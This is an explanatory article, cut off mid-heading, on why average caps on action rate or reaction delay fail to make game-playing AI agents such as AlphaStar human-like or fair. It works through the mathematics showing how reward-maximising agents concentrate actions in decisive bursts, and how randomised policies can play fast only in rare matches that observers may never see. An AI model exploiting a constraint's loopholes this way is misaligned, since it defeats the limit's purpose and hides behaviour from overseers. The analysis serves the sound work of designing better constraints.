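# Limits on averages as a way to make AI agents human-like or fair opponents, and how agents get round them

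## What the limit is for and what it counts

A computer program can issue commands far faster than a person can. Designers who want an AI agent to act like a human, or to compete fairly with one, therefore often limit its speed. The limit is often an average or a total, such as a mean number of actions per minute, a mean reaction delay, or a budget of time or moves for the whole match. An agent can keep to such a limit and still be superhumanly fast in the few seconds that decide the result.

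An agent can be slower than its opponent on average but faster in a crucial fight. In December 2018, AlphaStar, DeepMind's agent for the strategy game StarCraft II, beat the professional player MaNa in a game while averaging about 180 commands a minute to his 270. Rick Korzekwa analyzed the recording for AI Impacts' *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*. He found that AlphaStar issued close to 500 commands a minute for five seconds, without wasted clicks, in the fight that probably won the game. He could not confirm that any professional exceeds 400 to 450 in combat.

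### An agent that maximises a score

AlphaStar learned much of its play by reinforcement learning, a method in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and becomes more likely to repeat whatever preceded a high one. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Human-Like RL Agents through Trajectory Optimization with Action Quantization*, give the aim in its standard form. The agent should choose its actions so as to maximise

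E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ) ]

where sₜ is the state of the game at step t, aₜ the action, R the reward for taking that action in that state, and γ a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. E stands for the expected value, since games contain chance. For StarCraft II, Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues (2017), in *StarCraft II*, set the reward at 1 for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss.

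Nothing in that sum depends on how people play, so an agent gets the same 1 whether it out-thinks its opponent or out-clicks him. If a designer forbids some behaviour, training continues with the behaviours that are still allowed. If saving up actions for the decisive fight wins more games, the agent will tend to learn to do that, even if it has no intention of evading the rule.

Vinyals and colleagues offered a second reward, the running score that the game's developer, Blizzard, shows to players after a match. It adds up a player's resources, upgrades, buildings and living units. This score is a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of the property that one cares about. An agent that mines minerals and never attacks can raise its score without winning. A cap on actions relies on a proxy too. The designer cares about what human hands and attention can manage, but measures commands per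 minute. The cap is therefore open to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking what it stood for once someone uses it as a target or control.

### What the number counts

Actions per minute (APM) is the number of commands a player issues per minute, including repeated and pointless ones. Selecting a unit, ordering it to move and assigning it to a hotkey all count. There is no standard algorithm for the count, according to Liquipedia's *Actions per Minute*, an entry in a wiki that players maintain. Blizzard changed its own method in patch 1.4 of StarCraft II, which stopped counting repeated selections. Before then, a player who cycled three times through three groups of units without giving any orders scored nine actions. Some games also report effective actions per minute (EPM), which, as the computing dictionary TechTerms explains, leaves out redundant commands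 such as a second and third click on the same spot.

What is counted matters even more for an agent. To move a unit, a human presses a key, perhaps holds down another to queue the order, and clicks on a destination. In the interface that Vinyals and colleagues built, all of this is one action. A limit on agent actions is therefore different from a limit on key presses, even when the number is the same.

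A limit also depends on the clock used to measure it, so a rule for an agent has to state which clock it uses. The agents in that paper act once every 8 frames, which the paper equates with about 180 APM, a reasonable rate for an intermediate player. StarCraft II runs at 22.4 frames per second on its fast setting and 16 on normal, so one action every 8 frames is 168 actions per real minute on fast and 120 on normal. According to Liquipedia's *Game Speed*, the game's own displays now always use real time.

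Match-wide APM is an aggregate statistic, one number that summarises many actions or moments. An average cap is a rule that such a statistic may not exceed a set value over a whole match or over many matches. If an agent issues n₁ commands in the first minute, n₂ in the second and so on for T minutes, the cap reads

(n₁ + n₂ + … + n_T) / T ≤ c.

A total budget limits the total number of actions in a match instead of the average rate. The two rules are equivalent if match length is fixed, but can differ if it varies. An agent that takes 3,000 actions averages 150 APM over a twenty-minute match, but 300 APM if it wins in ten minutes. Neither rule restricts when the agent acts, so both allow bursts, which are short periods when the action rate is far above the match average.

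Reaction delay is the time between an event that the agent could observe and the agent's response to it. *The World Won't Wait* (2026), a study of agents in games that keep running while the agent decides, distinguishes the time tᵒ of the observation, the time tʳ at which the agent has its answer, and the time tᵃ at which the action takes effect. Response latency is tʳ − tᵒ. Action age is tᵃ − tᵒ, which includes any wait for the next moment at which the game accepts a command. If the agent has an answer 60 milliseconds after the observation and the game accepts it 90 milliseconds after the observation, the latency is 60 milliseconds and the action age is 90. If the event happened 40 milliseconds before the observation, the full reaction delay is 130 milliseconds. A designer who announces "a delay of 100 milliseconds" could mean any of these three quantities.

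### Three purposes for one cap

A researcher may want to measure how well an agent decides, and treat speed as a confounder, because an agent can also win by being fast. *GameWorld* (2026), a benchmark for AI models that play video games, removes this confounder by pausing the game while the model thinks. Time pressure can affect scores greatly. In *Gym-Anything-RT* (2026), OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra solved 9.0% of a set of small real-time games at natural speed, 57.0% when they were slowed 64 times, and 75.0% with pauses.

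The model in that experiment was too slow, as general-purpose models now usually are. In the games of *Realtime-Bench* (2026), people acted every 0.87 seconds on average and the models every 2.9 to 11.1 seconds, or roughly 5 to 21 times a minute. A cap of 200 APM would not affect these models. Speed caps matter for agents like AlphaStar, which train on one game and respond within a fraction of a second, and they will matter for general-purpose models if those become fast.

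A limit doesn't have to be realistic if it is only used for measurement. One participant in the online discussion of the AI Impacts article proposed a delay of 400 to 500 milliseconds, which would make very fast clicking much less useful. An agent that won with this delay would have won because of its decisions, but it would hardly look human and the terms would not be equal.

Human-like behaviour is a separate aim, which matters for game characters and training partners. Guo and colleagues showed people simulated hands opening doors and twirling pens. The viewers easily picked out the ordinary reinforcement-learning agents but struggled to pick out those that the paper's method had restricted to short sequences of movement learned from human demonstrations. The other common approach is to rule out what no human would do, which is easier than deciding which humans to copy, according to *Playstyle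 and Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

A cap on speed belongs to this second route, but it addresses only a small part of what makes an agent seem human. In *The Many Challenges of Human-Like Agents in Virtual Game Environments*, Świechowski and Ślęzak (2025) list pixel-perfect aim and reaction time among the signs that betray a bot, along with the absence of idle behaviour such as wandering about, admiring the scenery and running in circles for fun. They add that bots without their precision often play too badly to be believable. Even if an agent has human pauses, stray clicks and a wobbling cursor, and spectators may take it for a person, its opponent could reasonably call the match unfair if the agent reads the position of every visible unit from a list instead of having to look around the map.

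That complaint concerns the third purpose, a fair contest for a human opponent. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, the paper on AlphaStar's later version, justifies the agent's limits on the grounds that the game's designers had human reaction times and action rates in mind, and that without such limits it becomes a different game. DeepMind (2019) set the stronger limits on action frequency with a professional player, Dario "TLO" Wünsch. In a statement that Vice printed, he called the agent's control excellent and precise but said it "doesn't feel superhuman".

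Despite his approval, the agent did not look human. DeepMind let this version play anonymously on the public European ladder, and according to AI Impacts, some players later recognised it from the recordings. It never used control groups, the numbered shortcuts that practically every strong player uses to select units. A fair contest also doesn't test strategy alone, since a professional who beats another with quicker hands has won fairly.

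Organisers tend to combine these purposes. In November 2025 Elon Musk challenged T1, the world champions in the team game League of Legends, to play his company's model Grok 5. According to International Business Times' *Elon Musk's Grok AI vs Faker*, the model would see the game through a camera pointed at a monitor and would react and click no faster than a professional. As of April 2026 the match had no confirmed date. Musk presented it as a test of progress towards general intelligence, so his purpose was measurement. T1's best-known player, Lee "Faker" Sang-hyeok, wants equal reaction speed so that judgement and positioning decide the match, as NOWnews' *LOL電競世紀對決！Faker霸氣喊話：人類的直覺AI是無法完全趕上的* reports. He is asking for both a fair contest and a measurement of strategy. For either purpose, the limit "no faster than a professional" must specify whether it applies to the mean or to every click.

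The word "fairness", from here on, refers mainly to the third purpose: the fairness of a contest between an agent and a human.

### Seven ways for a contest to be unfair

In *Leveling the Playing Field*, Canaan, Salge and colleagues (2019) sorted complaints about matches between humans and machines, from backgammon to StarCraft II, into seven dimensions of fairness, each a matter of degree.

| Dimension | What the two sides would have to share | Example of a difference |
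|---|---|---|
| Input | What they perceive, and how | A human clicks on a unit to read its health; an agent may receive the health of every unit in sight |
| Output | Available actions, speed, strength and precision | An agent names an ability and its target; a human needs keys and an imprecise mouse |
| Experience | Time and conditions of practice | AlphaStar's agents each played the equivalent of hundreds of years |
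| Knowledge | Information that others compiled | The chess computer Deep Blue had a database of openings |
| Compute | Processing power | Watts, money and positions searched all give different comparisons |
| Psychological | Fear, joy, mental fatigue | The chess champion Garry Kasparov needed rest |
| Common sense | Everyday knowledge | A human expects a cracked wall to give way to a bomb |

A cap on actions per minute (APM) limits only how often an agent acts. An agent under the cap may still aim perfectly or see the whole map.

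Players don't normally expect to be equal in every respect. Contests between humans have rules about input and output, such as weight classes and bans on certain substances, but competitors are praised for knowing more or staying calmer under pressure. Canaan and colleagues start from the common view that a contest is unfair when circumstances that should not affect the game substantially favour one side. Strength can fairly decide a weightlifting contest, but chess would be unfair if the physically stronger player received better pieces. They borrow the phrase "preserving the essence of the game" from researchers who planned football matches between people and robots. If the robots win under rules that preserve that essence, most people will agree that they won at football.

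They conclude that no comparison between a human and an AI can be completely fair. Artificial players differ from people, and from one another, in so many of these respects that only a system essentially equivalent to a flesh-and-blood human, with a human history, would be equal in all of them. The argument is aimed mainly at the inference from winning a game to having human-level intelligence, and it is strong there. It is weaker as an objection to a particular contest, because not every dimension matters to every game (nobody thinks a robotic arm would have made AlphaGo's match at Go fairer). They also expressly decline to infer that benchmarks with unequal players are worthless. A fair contest requires near-equality only in the things the game is not supposed to test, and it remains open whether speed is one of them.

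### Speed as part of the skill

A former semi-professional StarCraft II player who had coached at all levels argued, in the discussion of Korzekwa's article, that the debate over APM rested on a misunderstanding. He said that skill at StarCraft is the ability to work out very quickly which actions are needed. A beginner spends seconds on a decision that a professional makes in milliseconds, after years in which the right moves have become instinctive. In his view, professionals are limited by how fast they can think rather than how fast they can move their hands. MaNa could switch between control groups at more than 600 APM, but no professional fights at that rate, because nobody can think of 600 useful commands a minute. A person would also lose to DeepMind's program AlphaZero at speed chess, for reasons other than hand speed. Capping the agent's rate would therefore remove the ability being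 tested. He concluded that anyone who wants to study slow planning should choose another game.

The argument is right that a limit on commands is also a limit on decisions, which designers of caps easily overlook. Nearly every useful command in a StarCraft battle is a small decision, so no cap can isolate "pure strategy". The claim about hands is weaker, because tapping two familiar keys is much easier than clicking accurately on a series of moving units. AI Impacts makes the same point about a burst of 600 APM by Serral, then a top player, in which about a third of the commands came from holding down a key. The former player himself conceded that AlphaStar had not played a fair fight, but he doubted that any correction would satisfy the critics, because they could always move on from speed to precision and then to eyesight.

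Another participant accepted that hand and mind are inseparable in a human player, but concluded that the limiter is there to make the measurement valid by removing a confounding factor, not to make the match fair. Since nobody can find the exact point of equality, he wrote, the designer should set the limit slightly below it, so that a victory for the agent would almost certainly come from better decisions. That seems the sounder advice for anyone who wants to measure strategy. A match-wide average gives neither that limit nor the one needed by an organiser who regards speed as part of the game, which is the rate of meaningful commands that the best humans reach during fights.

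## Calculating what an average cap permits

A designer capping an agent's average speed should first work out the fastest burst the cap allows. A cap of c actions per minute (APM) over a match of T minutes limits only the total number of actions, to cT. At 180 APM over ten minutes, the agent has 1,800 actions. It can reach the same average by playing at a steady 180 APM or by playing at 120 APM for nine minutes (1,080 actions) and 720 APM for the remaining minute.

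### What a burst costs

Suppose the agent plays at a quiet rate r for most of the match and at a higher rate b during bursts that last s minutes in all. It keeps to the cap if

bs + r(T − s) ≤ cT, or equivalently b ≤ r + (c − r)T/s.

The term (c − r)T is the number of actions the agent can add to its bursts on top of its quiet rate, which in the example is 60 × 10 = 600. If the agent packs these into one minute, it reaches 720 APM. If it packs them into five seconds, the formula gives 7,320 APM, but an agent that can issue at most one command per frame in StarCraft II, which runs at 22.4 frames per second, can't exceed 1,344 APM. The 600 extra actions are enough for about 29 seconds at that maximum.

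Short bursts hardly affect the average. Against MaNa, AlphaStar played at nearly 500 APM for five seconds, which took about 42 commands, only 27 more than five seconds at 180 APM. In a ten-minute match under a cap of 180, an agent could offset that burst by playing at 177 APM the rest of the time. Under a cap of 120, it could do so by playing at 117 APM. Lowering the cap therefore slows the quiet parts of the match long before it limits bursts in a fight.

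What the cap permits also depends on when the referee checks the average. If the check comes only at the end, the agent can burst first and slow down afterwards. If the average so far may never exceed the cap, the agent has to play slowly before it bursts, but seven minutes at 120 APM already leave it 420 unused actions. If the rule limits the average rather than the total, the agent gains from a longer match, because every further minute at 120 APM adds 60 actions it can use in the next fight.

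A rule about mean reaction delay is even weaker than a cap on average actions. If an agent must average at least 250 milliseconds over 100 reactions, its delays must add up to at least 25,000 milliseconds. It can meet the rule with 99 reactions of 50 milliseconds each and one of 20.05 seconds, to something unimportant. Because a delay can be any length, one very slow response can offset any number of fast ones, whereas an agent can't issue fewer than zero actions in a quiet minute, which limits how many it can save for busier ones.

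### The Markov bound

Because action rates can't be negative, an average cap does restrict how often an agent can be fast. Markov's inequality, an elementary result in probability, gives the exact restriction. Divide the match into N windows of equal length, let xᵢ be the action rate in window i, and let q be the share of windows in which the rate is at least k times the cap. Those windows alone contribute at least q × kc to the average, and the others can't bring it down again. So

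q × kc ≤ (x₁ + x₂ + … + x_N) / N ≤ c, and therefore q ≤ 1/k.

If an agent's average is capped at 180 APM, it can play at 720 APM or more in at most a quarter of the windows. A ten-minute match has 120 five-second windows, so the agent could play 30 of them at 720 APM, or 43 at 500 APM. This cap is very loose, since one such window was probably enough to beat MaNa.

Nobody can improve on the bound without knowing more about the agent, because an agent that plays at k times the cap in 1/k of the windows and does nothing in the others meets it exactly. In StarCraft II, of course, an agent that did nothing for most of the match would lose. If the designer knows that the agent needs at least r actions per minute at all times, the same argument applied to the rates above r gives

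q ≤ (c − r) / (kc − r).

With r = 120, the share of windows at 720 APM falls from a quarter to a tenth, matching the one minute in ten in the first example. The number of five-second windows at 500 APM falls from 43 to 18. This estimate is better, but the agent still has far more fast windows than it needs, and neither formula restricts which windows can be fast.

### Where an optimiser spends its actions

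An agent that maximises its reward will tend to put the fast windows where they do most good. Let xₜ now be the number of actions in window t, m the largest number that the game or the interface accepts in one window, and B = cT the budget. In the simplest model, every action in window t adds the same amount vₜ to the expected reward. The agent's problem is then to

maximise v₁x₁ + v₂x₂ + … + v_N x_N, subject to x₁ + x₂ + … + x_N ≤ B and 0 ≤ xₜ ≤ m.

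The best plan is to use all m actions in the most valuable window, then in the next most valuable, and so on until the budget runs out. Under any other plan, the agent could increase its reward without changing the total by moving an action from a less valuable window to a more valuable one that still has room. With one-minute windows, a budget of 1,800 actions and a maximum of 720 per window, the agent plays two minutes at 720 APM and one at 360, and is idle for the other seven.

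The idle minutes come from the assumption that every action in a window is worth the same. In practice the first few actions of a quiet minute are worth a great deal, since a player who never builds workers will have no army. Let Vₜ(x) be the value of x actions in window t, and suppose that each further action adds less than the one before. At the best plan there is a single number λ such that

Vₜ′(xₜ) = λ

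in every window that is neither empty nor full, where Vₜ′ is the value of one more action. If one more action were worth more in one window than in another, the agent would gain by moving it. In a full window another action may be worth more than λ, but there is no room for it, and in an empty one even the first action is worth no more than λ. The number λ is the price of an action: it is how much the expected reward would rise if the budget were one action larger.

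For example, let Vₜ(x) = wₜ ln x, so that each doubling of the actions in a window adds the same value, and the weight wₜ is how much the window matters. Then Vₜ′(x) = wₜ/x, and the best xₜ is wₜ/λ, which is proportional to the weight. If nine quiet minutes each have a weight of 1 and one battle minute has a weight of 6, the 1,800 actions divide into 15 shares of 120, so the agent plays the quiet minutes at 120 APM and the battle at 720. An agent would arrive at this profile just by playing as well as the cap allows, since the battle matters six times as much as any other minute.

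If the battle's weight were only 1.2, the best plan would be 212 APM in the battle and 176 elsewhere. So an average cap does little harm when actions are worth about the same at all times, because the agent gains little by shifting them from one time to another, or when m is only slightly above the cap. Human play gives a rough test of the first condition. If good players speed up sharply in fights, actions are probably worth more then, and the designer should expect the agent to concentrate its budget there too.

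An agent may benefit from concentrating its actions even if no window is more important than any other. If a burst wins a fight only when it is faster than the opponent can respond, the second hundred actions in the burst may be more useful than the first hundred.

Information theory has a close parallel in the radio transmitter with a limit on its average power, which can send a steady weak signal or rare strong pulses. Verdú (2002) analysed such channels when power is scarce in *Spectral efficiency in the wideband regime*. Gursoy, Poor and Verdú explain in *The Noncoherent Rician Fading Channel* that if the receiver has imperfect knowledge of the fading (random changes in the signal's strength), the transmitter needs higher and higher peaks to reach the channel's capacity as the average power approaches zero. In the limit, it is silent almost all the time and sends a strong pulse with vanishing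 probability, which engineers call flash signalling. Every moment is equally good for sending, but in their formula for a channel with no steady component, the information received at low power depends on the average of the squared power, so one pulse with twice the power conveys more information than two ordinary ones. This advantage depends on the unknown fading. On a channel without fading, on-off pulses take more than six times the bandwidth of a standard scheme of constant strength, according to Verdú's *Efficient Use of Bandwidth in the Wideband Regime*. Sethuraman and Hajek restricted the bursts by adding a hard limit on peak power in *Low SNR Capacity of Fading Channels with Peak and Average Power Constraints*. The signal that maximises one of their bounds on capacity is always either at full peak or off, like windows that are filled to m or left empty.

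### Caps on an expected cost

So far the cap has applied to each match. The usual training methods limit an expected value instead, which is looser. Their standard model is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), and the standard reference is Eitan Altman's book of 1999, *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. Its publisher, Routledge, describes the subject as a single controller with several objectives, such as keeping delays short and throughput high. Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, define the problem, following Altman, as the search for a policy π, a rule for choosing actions, that will

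maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d, where J_f(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ f(sₜ, aₜ) ].

J_R is the expected total reward, as before. C is a second function that assigns a cost to each action in each state, J_C is the expected total cost, and d is its limit. There may be several costs, each with its own limit. To cap actions, a designer can set C to 1 whenever the agent issues a command and to 0 otherwise, without discounting. J_C is then the expected number of commands in a match, so a cap of 180 APM in ten-minute matches makes d equal to 1,800.

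An agent can satisfy this limit by staying within 1,800 commands in every match, or by playing nine matches out of ten at 120 APM and the tenth at 720 APM throughout. In the second case, it can save the fast match for an opponent who would otherwise beat it. That opponent faces an agent playing at four times the stated cap, even though the agent's average is within the limit.

*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, a 2020 blog post on Altman's theorems, gives a small example of such a trade. An agent starts on the left or the right, and only its first step counts. On the right it earns a point of reward and a point of credit. On the left it can stay put and earn nothing, or move, gaining a point of reward and losing a point of credit. Its expected credit must not be negative. If the agent starts on the left 60% of the time, it can move in up to two-thirds of those cases, because the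 expected loss of 0.6 × 2/3 = 0.4 credit then equals the expected credit from starting on the right. If it starts on the left half the time or less, it can move every time. A rule applied to each start separately would forbid the move.

The best policy in the 60% case has to randomise, because always moving breaks the constraint and always staying wastes the credit. González-Hernández and Villarreal (2009) prove a general version for limits on long-run average cost in *Optimal policies for constrained average-cost Markov decision processes*. With K constraints, and under mild conditions, some optimal policy is a mixture of at most K + 1 policies that don't randomise, so two are enough for a single cap. The agent that plays nine matches slowly and one fast uses a mixture of this kind. Someone who watched only a few of its matches might never see it play fast.

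Limits on expected frequencies can also conflict with Bellman's principle of optimality, which holds that the remainder of an optimal plan is itself optimal from the point it has reached. According to a short paper from 1996, *On constrained Markov decision processes*, the only optimal policy may violate this principle. This is probably because the agent's allowance in one course of events depends on what it would have used in others that never happened. The paper notes that constraints on each actual run don't have this defect. Ross and Varadarajan (1991) studied a constraint of that stricter kind, in which the long-run average cost must stay within the limit with probability one. Slow runs then can't offset a fast one, but the agent can still act in bursts within a run. Only a limit on short windows or on the tail of the distribution would prevent that.

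Agents usually learn under a CMDP by way of the price λ. The method combines the reward and the constraint in one expression, called the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ (J_C(π) − d).

Training adjusts both the policy, to increase L, and λ. If the expected cost is above d, λ rises and each command reduces the agent's reward by more. If it is below d, λ falls and each command reduces the reward by less. The agent therefore learns to issue a command only where it expects to gain more than λ, which is the allocation rule derived above, and nobody has to calculate the value of a window. Because λ falls while the agent is under its allowance, training pushes the agent towards the cap if extra speed helps at all.

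Even the right λ can fail when used as a fixed penalty per action, as the two-state example shows. At λ = 1, moving from the left earns one point and incurs a penalty of one, so it is worth exactly as much as staying. A policy that breaks the constraint then scores the same as one that satisfies it, and the agent may learn either.

### Average frequencies in game development

Roy and colleagues applied this method to computer-controlled characters in video games, doing much of the work at Ubisoft La Forge, a game publisher's research group. They were responding to a practical difficulty with the usual approach, which subtracts a penalty for each lapse and leaves the designer to guess the weights. They wanted an agent to run to a goal in an arena while looking at a marker 90% of the time, staying out of lava 99% of the time and avoiding running out of energy 99% of the time. They tried seven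 penalty weights per requirement, from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the main reward. With the marker alone, all seven runs met the requirement. With the marker and the lava, only 2 of 49 runs produced an agent that met both requirements and performed well. With all three requirements, none of the 343 runs did.

They replaced the weights with target rates. Each cost is an indicator, which equals 1 at a step where the behaviour occurs and 0 otherwise. Its average is the share of steps with that behaviour, so a designer can set the limits without experiments: at most 10% of steps looking away from the marker, 40% off the ground, and 1% each in lava, above the speed limit and below the minimum energy. The Lagrangian method then finds the weights during training.

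An agent trained under any one of these constraints solved the task within 3 million steps, but an agent trained under all five obeyed them and never learned to reach the goal. The researchers solved this by adding a constraint that the agent should reach its goal in 99% of episodes, and by using that constraint's multiplier to strengthen the main reward as well. The resulting agent met every limit and completed the task. The method also worked with four behavioural constraints in a much larger world with buildings, uneven ground and jump-pads, after up to 50 million steps.

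This is good evidence that a designer can get the average frequencies she asks for, but much weaker evidence about what happens at any particular moment. The algorithm compares each limit with an average over a batch of recent steps (2,000 in the arena), not with the record of a single episode. An agent allowed to spend 1% of its time in lava can use all of that time on the one shortcut that matters. An indicator also ignores the size of a lapse, so a step just above the speed limit counts the same as one at full speed. Roy and colleagues even let the agent observe its rate of each restricted behaviour so far in the episode and the time remaining. They don't report that it used this information to time its lapses, and their results give average rates, which wouldn't show whether it did. But an agent under a match-wide cap on actions would need much the same information to decide how large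 a burst it could still make.

This may not matter for a background character, such as a guard who occasionally looks away from the marker at a convenient moment, but it is the central problem for an opponent in a competitive match.

### Later work

Roy's doctoral thesis, *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), reprints the study as a chapter. In *Towards Human-Like RL*, Ho, Hsieh and colleagues (2023) wanted to stop agents in 3D games from shaking and spinning in ways that people find unsettling. They argued that a designer can rarely choose a sensible limit on this behaviour beforehand. In a banana-collecting game, for instance, the agent needs to shake somewhat to play well. So they minimised the behaviour instead of capping it, and required a minimum level of performance. They suggest setting that minimum at 80% of the best score an unrestricted agent achieves.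 Their agents shook and spun much less while performing about as well. Compared with human players, they scored higher, spun slightly more and shook less.

This formulation removes the allowance, so the agent has no reason to use up a quota, but it still has an incentive to choose when to shake. An agent that must keep its score up while reducing its total shaking will first give up the shaking that doesn't help its score and keep the shaking that helps most. If it had to reduce fast clicking instead, the bursts that win fights would be the last it gave up.

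Two of Roy's co-authors later brought indicator costs and target rates to larger models. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) combines them with a method for fine-tuning language models, in which the model attempts a task several times and training favours the attempts that score above the group's average. One experiment used a small grid with lava and a battery, and set limits of 1% on stepping in lava and on low charge. In the version the researchers recommend, λ adjusted so that both rates rose towards 1%, and they describe the agent as using "its available cost budget". They count this as a success because a rival version had needlessly kept both rates near zero. For a designer who regards a cap as a safeguard, the result directly shows an agent learning to use what the cap allows.

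The same study shows that an agent trained under a limit may not keep to it in use. The researchers trained a driving model to avoid at-fault collisions and to stay on the drivable area, with a target of 99% for each. It achieved 95.7% and 92.8% on the recorded scenes of a difficult test set, and 85.3% and 83.0% on harder synthetic scenes. The model still stayed on the drivable area more often than before this training, when it did so in 78.9% of the recorded scenes and 75.6% of the synthetic ones. If a developer reports that an agent was trained under an average cap of 180 APM, an organiser still has to count the agent's commands in actual matches.

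## Checking an action-rate cap: AlphaStar's matches of December 2018

AlphaStar's matches of December 2018 led to the best-documented dispute over an agent's speed, because DeepMind published recordings of the games and its developers described the limits they had set. On 12 December the agent beat Dario "TLO" Wünsch in all five games. A week later it beat Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz by the same score. DeepMind counted MaNa among the ten strongest players of the Protoss, one of the game's three races. Both sides played the Protoss in every game, always on the same map, although TLO normally plays the Zerg. DeepMind kept the results secret until a broadcast on 24 January 2019. In one more game during the broadcast, MaNa beat a newer version of the agent that had to move the game's camera as a human does.

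### DeepMind's averages

The post that accompanied the broadcast, DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), gives average rates of 277 APM for AlphaStar, 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO. DeepMind concluded that the agent won through "superior macro and micro-strategic decision-making", meaning better management of its economy and its units, rather than a higher click rate, faster reactions or direct access to the game's data. *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration*, a report on the StarCraft site TL.net, repeated these averages after stating that the agent's speed had been kept in line with that of professionals.

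A mean over a whole match can't support DeepMind's conclusion, because five seconds of fast clicking barely change the mean. DeepMind's other evidence was that, on its internal leaderboard, an agent that had to move the camera was almost as strong as one that saw the whole map at once. This suggests that the wider view wasn't decisive, but it isn't evidence about clicking speed, because DeepMind doesn't report that the camera version had to click more slowly.

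The post also had a chart of the distribution of each player's action rate. Irpan (2019), a machine-learning researcher who used to follow professional StarCraft, noticed that AlphaStar's distribution had a lower mean than MaNa's but a longer tail. On 29 January, after players had complained, DeepMind added a clarification below the chart. DeepMind explained that TLO's figure was high because he used rapid-fire hot keys and key bindings that remove units from a control group and add them again. It also acknowledged that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were "sometimes higher than both players". DeepMind left its conclusion about the click rate in the post, although the clarification had removed most of the support for it.

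### The limits DeepMind set

DeepMind limited AlphaStar's peak action rate as well as its average. Irpan cites an online question session after the broadcast, in which the developers said that they had limited the agent's actions over four lengths of time and that the system ignored any action beyond these limits. Many people nevertheless came to believe that DeepMind had capped only the average. In the TL.net discussion *StarCraft II DeepMind demonstration Jan 24*, one participant wrote that the company's only mistake was the lack of a "proper peak-APM limit".

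| Period | Limit in APM | Actions allowed in the period |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 600 | 50 |
| 15 seconds | 400 | 100 |
| 30 seconds | 320 | 160 |
| 60 seconds | 300 | 300 |

The developers named no separate cap on the average action rate over a whole match, though a limit of 300 actions in every minute implies one. The averages in DeepMind's post therefore described how the agent had played, not the rule it played under, and DeepMind used them as evidence of fairness.

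The third column shows how much the rule allowed. An agent can take 50 actions in five seconds and another 50 in the next five, playing at 600 APM for ten seconds. That uses up its allowance of 100 actions in fifteen seconds, so it must then stop for five seconds, and it has 60 actions for the fifteen seconds after that. Ten seconds is a long time in a StarCraft fight, twice as long as the burst in game 2 that probably beat MaNa.

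The shortest limit does not require an agent to spread its 50 actions evenly over five seconds, either. An agent issuing one command per frame, or 1,344 APM, uses all 50 in 2.2 seconds and still obeys the rule if it then waits. Irpan suggested adding a limit over about one second to prevent this.

Viewers of the broadcast saw AlphaStar's rate reach 900 and even 1,500 APM, which seemed to break the limits. The developers explained that the game's own counter counts an order with a target, such as an attack on a particular unit, as two actions, and a selection or an order without a target as one. The counter can therefore show up to 1,200 APM for an agent that takes 50 actions in five seconds, so a reading of 900 is consistent with the limits.

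A reading of 1,500 needs another explanation. The limiter may have checked separate five-second blocks, which would have let the agent bunch its actions at the end of one block and the start of the next. Or it may have measured time at the game's normal speed, in which case 50 actions in five seconds would amount to 840 APM in real time and up to 1,680 on the counter. The developers' reply didn't settle this. Anyone checking a cap against a recording first needs to know whether the limiter and the counter use the same unit and the same clock.

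### What human players' APM consists of

The developers said they had based their limits on human statistics, after consulting TLO and Blizzard. Professionals do reach 600 APM over five seconds, but a limit set at that rate doesn't account for what they are doing when they reach it.

Korzekwa's analysis for AI Impacts lists the commands behind the peaks in the second game between MaNa and AlphaStar. MaNa's highest five-second rate, 615 APM, came early, when he was switching back and forth between his workers and the building that produces them, mostly without giving an order to either. Korzekwa isn't sure why. MaNa may have been warming up his fingers, watching two things at once or filling a slow stretch, but the switching probably had little effect on the game.

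Serral played at 600 APM for ten seconds, exactly as long as DeepMind's limits allowed the agent to play at that rate. About a third of his actions in that burst came from holding down a key. He had just finished directing two battles and was turning larvae into soldiers at his base, so his list of commands contains long runs of the same two orders. With altered settings, a keyboard can repeat a key more than 100 times a second, which would register as over 6,000 APM.

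Korzekwa also tried inflating his own rate. In an ordinary game against StarCraft's built-in opponent, he averaged 50 APM. In another, he clicked and switched groups needlessly whenever he wasn't fighting, and averaged 130. He did about equally well in both. These are only two games by one amateur, but they show how little a match-wide average reflects useful work.

Human players can physically reach 600 APM, but DeepMind applied that limit to an agent that could use each of its 50 actions to give an accurate order to a different unit.

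Counting only effective actions would help, but someone has to decide which actions are effective. According to Liquipedia, calculations of effective APM for the first StarCraft rest on a strong assumption that there is a universally effective way to play. A third click on the same spot is easy to dismiss, but MaNa's switching between groups is harder to classify because he may have been using it to watch his workers and his base at the same time.

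The choice of software also affects the measured rate. Sc2gears, a program that analyses recordings, leaves out the first 90 seconds of a game by default, according to its manual, *APM types*. That can remove much of the warming up. The two published comparisons of AlphaStar with MaNa also give different figures. DeepMind reports averages of 277 APM for AlphaStar and 390 for MaNa, while Korzekwa reports 180 and 270 for game 2. Different games, counting rules or clocks could explain this, but neither DeepMind nor Korzekwa says which did. AlphaStar's average is about 70% of MaNa's in both comparisons, so the ratio seems more reliable than the absolute numbers. When an agent's rate is compared with a human's, both should come from the same program.

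### Did wasted clicks explain the loose limits?

AlphaStar wasted actions too. It began its training by imitating recordings of human games, and the developers said it often repeated move orders, which made its effective rate substantially lower than its APM. In a critique that Boing Boing excerpted, Aleksi Pietikäinen argued that this habit explained the agent's speed. He suggested that the agent couldn't unlearn needless clicking, so DeepMind had to loosen the limits to leave room for useful actions, and that this let the agent find strategies that depended on bursts of superhuman speed.

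The developers said that early agents trained at very low APM did not control individual units in fights at all, which fits this account. But an agent with few actions might neglect its units even if it wasted none, because it needs those actions for its economy. Critics of Pietikäinen's theory also pointed out that, instead of loosening the limit, DeepMind could more easily have removed redundant clicks from the recordings before training or given the agent a tiny penalty for every click. The developers' own explanation, that they copied human figures, is simpler and enough to account for a limit of 600. In any case, the bursts can't be excused as wasted clicks, since Korzekwa found none in AlphaStar's fastest fighting.

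### Korzekwa's comparison of fights

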